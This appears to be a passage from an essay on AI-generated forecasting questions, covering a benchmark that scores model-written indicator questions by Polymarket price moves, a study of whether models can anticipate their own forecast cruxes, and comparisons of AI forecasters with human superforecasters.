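
The last term averages to zero if the average later price equals the earlier one. In the example, a 20% chance of rising 20 points balances an 80% chance of falling 5. That leaves the average fall in entropy, which is the definition of VOI. Dai and colleagues checked the assumption by sorting their cases into ten groups by starting price. In every group, the average later price was within one percentage point of the average earlier one.

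Averaging the fall in entropy directly is an alternative, but it usually gives noisier results when price changes are small. It also gives strange scores to individual questions. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, entropy rises, so the news would score −0.53 bits, whereas the divergence gives it 0.74 bits.

### Slightly better than picking a random hour

The researchers compared the models' scores with two reference scores. One is the average score at a random hour in the window, which shows how much prices move anyway. The other is the score at the hour with the largest movement, which nobody could have known in advance.

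| Writer of the questions | Average score (bits) | Resolvable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 94% |
| Random hour | 0.007 | – |
| Best hour in hindsight | 0.129 | – |

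Only the top three models beat the random hour by a statistically significant margin. For a market at 50%, the best model's average is equivalent to a move to about 57%, compared with 55% for the random hour and 71% for the hindsight maximum. Unresolvable questions scored zero, so models couldn't gain by being vague. Choosing an event that would change people's minds was harder than writing a resolvable question, which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, did about as often as the best models.

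The exact ranking is unreliable. When the researchers averaged the fall in entropy instead, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, but GPT-5.4 dropped to sixth and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to fourth. The evidence that more capable models score higher is more convincing, because scores had a correlation of 0.90 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. The researchers needed models trained before the markets resolved, so none of the eight is among the strongest available in late 2026. The correlation suggests that those newer models would do better.

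The method probably also undervalues questions that resolve no because nothing happened by the deadline, as about 64% of the proposed questions did. Traders can see the deadline approaching, so the price adjusts over several weeks, but the score measures only the change around the final day. For a milestone on a route to advanced AI, a missed date may be the most important evidence, and this method would record very little of it.

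Dai and colleagues also gave the questions and their eventual answers to three smaller models, which then forecast the market's outcome. With the questions from Claude Opus 4.6, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Because the models learned one fact from the future, this tests how useful the questions are rather than how well the models would forecast in practice. The questions from GPT-5.4 helped much less, although their market score was nearly as high. Many of its high-scoring questions were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a price while providing little evidence about the outcome. FutureSearch similarly noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would act within three months nearly always resolved no.

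### Arrested, or arrested and charged?

In October 2025, thieves stole crown jewels from the Louvre. One Polymarket question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November. DeepSeek V3.1 proposed asking whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by the same date.

The authorities announced two arrests on 25 October, and the market rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's question resolved then and scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges came four days later, after traders had taken the arrests into account, so DeepSeek's question scored only 0.002 bits. Two weaker models wrote questions about whether the jewels would be recovered or would appear on the public market. Neither happened during the window, and both questions scored close to zero.

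Small differences in wording were common. Among pairs of very similar questions that both contained a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers. Nearly a quarter of very similar pairs resolved differently.

The example also shows how CruxBench's measure differs from the one in the conditional trees study. On 21 October, before the arrests, a forecaster could have been asked how she would update if police arrested and charged someone by mid-November. Her answer would probably have been much the same as for an arrest alone, because a charge implies an arrest, so the two questions are about equally informative by the conditional trees measure. CruxBench favours the question that resolves first. That suits someone who wants an early warning, but it matters less to someone trying to find out what a forecast depends on.

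A poor question can also score highly. Another market was about whether the K-pop group NewJeans, which was in a contract dispute, would perform again in 2025. Llama 3.3 70B proposed asking whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. They announced their return, the price jumped, and the question scored 0.50 bits. But the answer would also have been yes if they had announced they were breaking up, so a forecaster who knew only the answer would have learned very little.

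A question writer could reduce the risk of choosing the wrong threshold by having a model draft several versions of the question with different thresholds. Forecasters could then say how they would update on the answer to each version, and the writer could see whether the threshold affected their updates before choosing one.

### Do models know what their own forecasts depend on?

The easiest way to find indicators is to ask a language model which events matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer describes the model's own reasoning. They had models forecast the same event many times and looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They counted such a question as one of the model's cruxes if a different answer to it could have changed the conclusion.

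The researchers compared three ways of finding cruxes. The method that used the least compute asked a model in advance where its forecasts would disagree. The next extracted the cruxes from the reasoning behind a single forecast. The method that used the most compared every pair of forecasts, and its results were the standard for judging the other two. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each, and 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 each.

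To measure agreement, the researchers grouped cruxes that the same evidence would settle and calculated the share of groups containing cruxes from both lists. Some overlap would occur by chance, so they also shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and recalculated the share.

| Method compared with many forecasts | Events | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruxes named in advance | Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
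| Cruxes named in advance | Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Cruxes from one forecast | Basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Cruxes from one forecast | Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes the model listed in advance were largely separate from those that emerged from all nine forecasts. If the model had correctly predicted where its forecasts would differ, the two lists would have mixed at least as well as the shuffled ones. When the model read one forecast first, its list came much closer but still missed many of the basketball cruxes that emerged from all nine.

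Missing information can't explain the basketball result, because the model that named the cruxes had the same scouting reports as the forecasters. On Metaculus, though, it had only the question, while the forecasters could search the web. Asking for more specific cruxes didn't increase the overlap, and the gap also appeared with three other families of models. But the main tests used small, cheap models, so stronger ones might be better at identifying what drives their own forecasts.

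A crux of this kind isn't necessarily a good forecasting question. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that its forecasts would differ over whether free throws would be decisive. One crux they did differ on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Anyone could look that up before the game, so it would be useful for checking the forecast but not as a leading indicator. Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally, whether it would change the forecast by one point or by 50, so the models may have missed mostly unimportant ones.

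The result is still a reason not to accept a model's list of indicators as an explanation of why it gave a particular probability. People's quick judgements of what matters can be unreliable too, but a researcher can run a model's forecast 30 times and compare the results, which isn't practical with a human panelist.

### AI forecasters as respondents

Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecaster as usually a general-purpose model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Some researchers already treat these systems as another group of respondents. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and written reasons from three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community.

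On short-term questions, the best systems have only recently caught up with very good human forecasters. In Metaculus's comparison of ten professionals with the ten best bots, the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026. By the summer, when Wilson found a statistical tie, the gap was 0.26 points. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

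Four of the ten professionals beat every bot that summer, down from nine in spring. A larger panel of bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 was 12 points behind the professionals. A researcher who wants AI respondents should therefore choose a few good ones instead of as many as possible.

The evidence from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, writes its own subquestions as part of its research.

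Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objected to that comparison. Its *Not So Fast* says the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also notes that some AI forecasts closely follow market prices. When GPT-4.5 was shown the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection about prices is serious for pathway questions, because copying a good market produces accurate forecasts but doesn't help on a question that has no market.

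### Questions with no market and no early answer

The instructions that Dai and colleagues gave their models describe a question whose answer will be known only in 20 years, and use nuclear safety in 2050 as an example, but the test covered markets that resolved within months. Drafting is the part of the method that should carry over best to questions about advanced AI decades from now, because a model can suggest hundreds of indicators and check each for loopholes whatever the date of the ultimate question.

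CruxBench's scoring works much less well for long-term questions on AI risk. It needs a busy market whose price is well away from 0% and 100%, and these questions have neither. An event that doubled the Metaculus forecast of near-extinction from AI, from 2% to 4%, would score only 0.011 bits, less than the best model's average on Polymarket. With so few forecasters, a change of that size might also come from a handful of people joining or leaving.

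A panel of AI forecasters could replace the market. Researchers would record its forecast of the ultimate question just before and just after each indicator resolved, and average the scores as before. The panel would always be available, and its members could answer the dozens of conditional questions that would exhaust a person. But the scores would measure how much each indicator changes the models' forecasts, which may differ from how much it should. If the same model wrote the indicators, resolved them and updated on them, one mistaken assumption about AI could affect every stage without anyone noticing.

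AI forecasters would make it easier to test whether predicted updates match real ones. People who took part in the conditional trees study may have lost interest by the time its questions resolve. With an AI system, a researcher could ask what it would forecast if an indicator event happened, wait for the question to resolve, then tell the same system the result and ask for a new forecast. A match would show that the system is consistent, but not that its forecast for 2100 is accurate.

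Indicators about AI may be harder to resolve than questions from the news. Dai and colleagues examined 50 of their unresolvable questions and found that half had failed because the data was unavailable or not detailed enough. About another third depended on events that outsiders couldn't reliably observe. Both problems affected the questions about *AI 2027*. If a resolving agent treats a lack of news as a "no", it could report that a route had been ruled out when it had only been kept secret.

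A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so most forecasts with unlikely conditions will never be scored, no matter how many AI systems make them. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did worse on conditional questions, which is a reason not to judge their conditional forecasts by their record on ordinary questions.

That weakness would be fairly easy to study on shorter questions. About 29% of FutureSearch's questions resolved yes within three months. If researchers used 1,000 similar events as conditions and chose outcomes that resolve soon afterwards, they could score about 290 forecasts that assumed the event would happen. Bosse and colleagues name conditional questions as perhaps the most promising extension of their system. A good record on short conditional questions would be a reason to take an AI forecaster seriously on similar timescales, such as on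 what would follow within a year if AI automated most AI research, but it would be much weaker support for a forecast about 2100.
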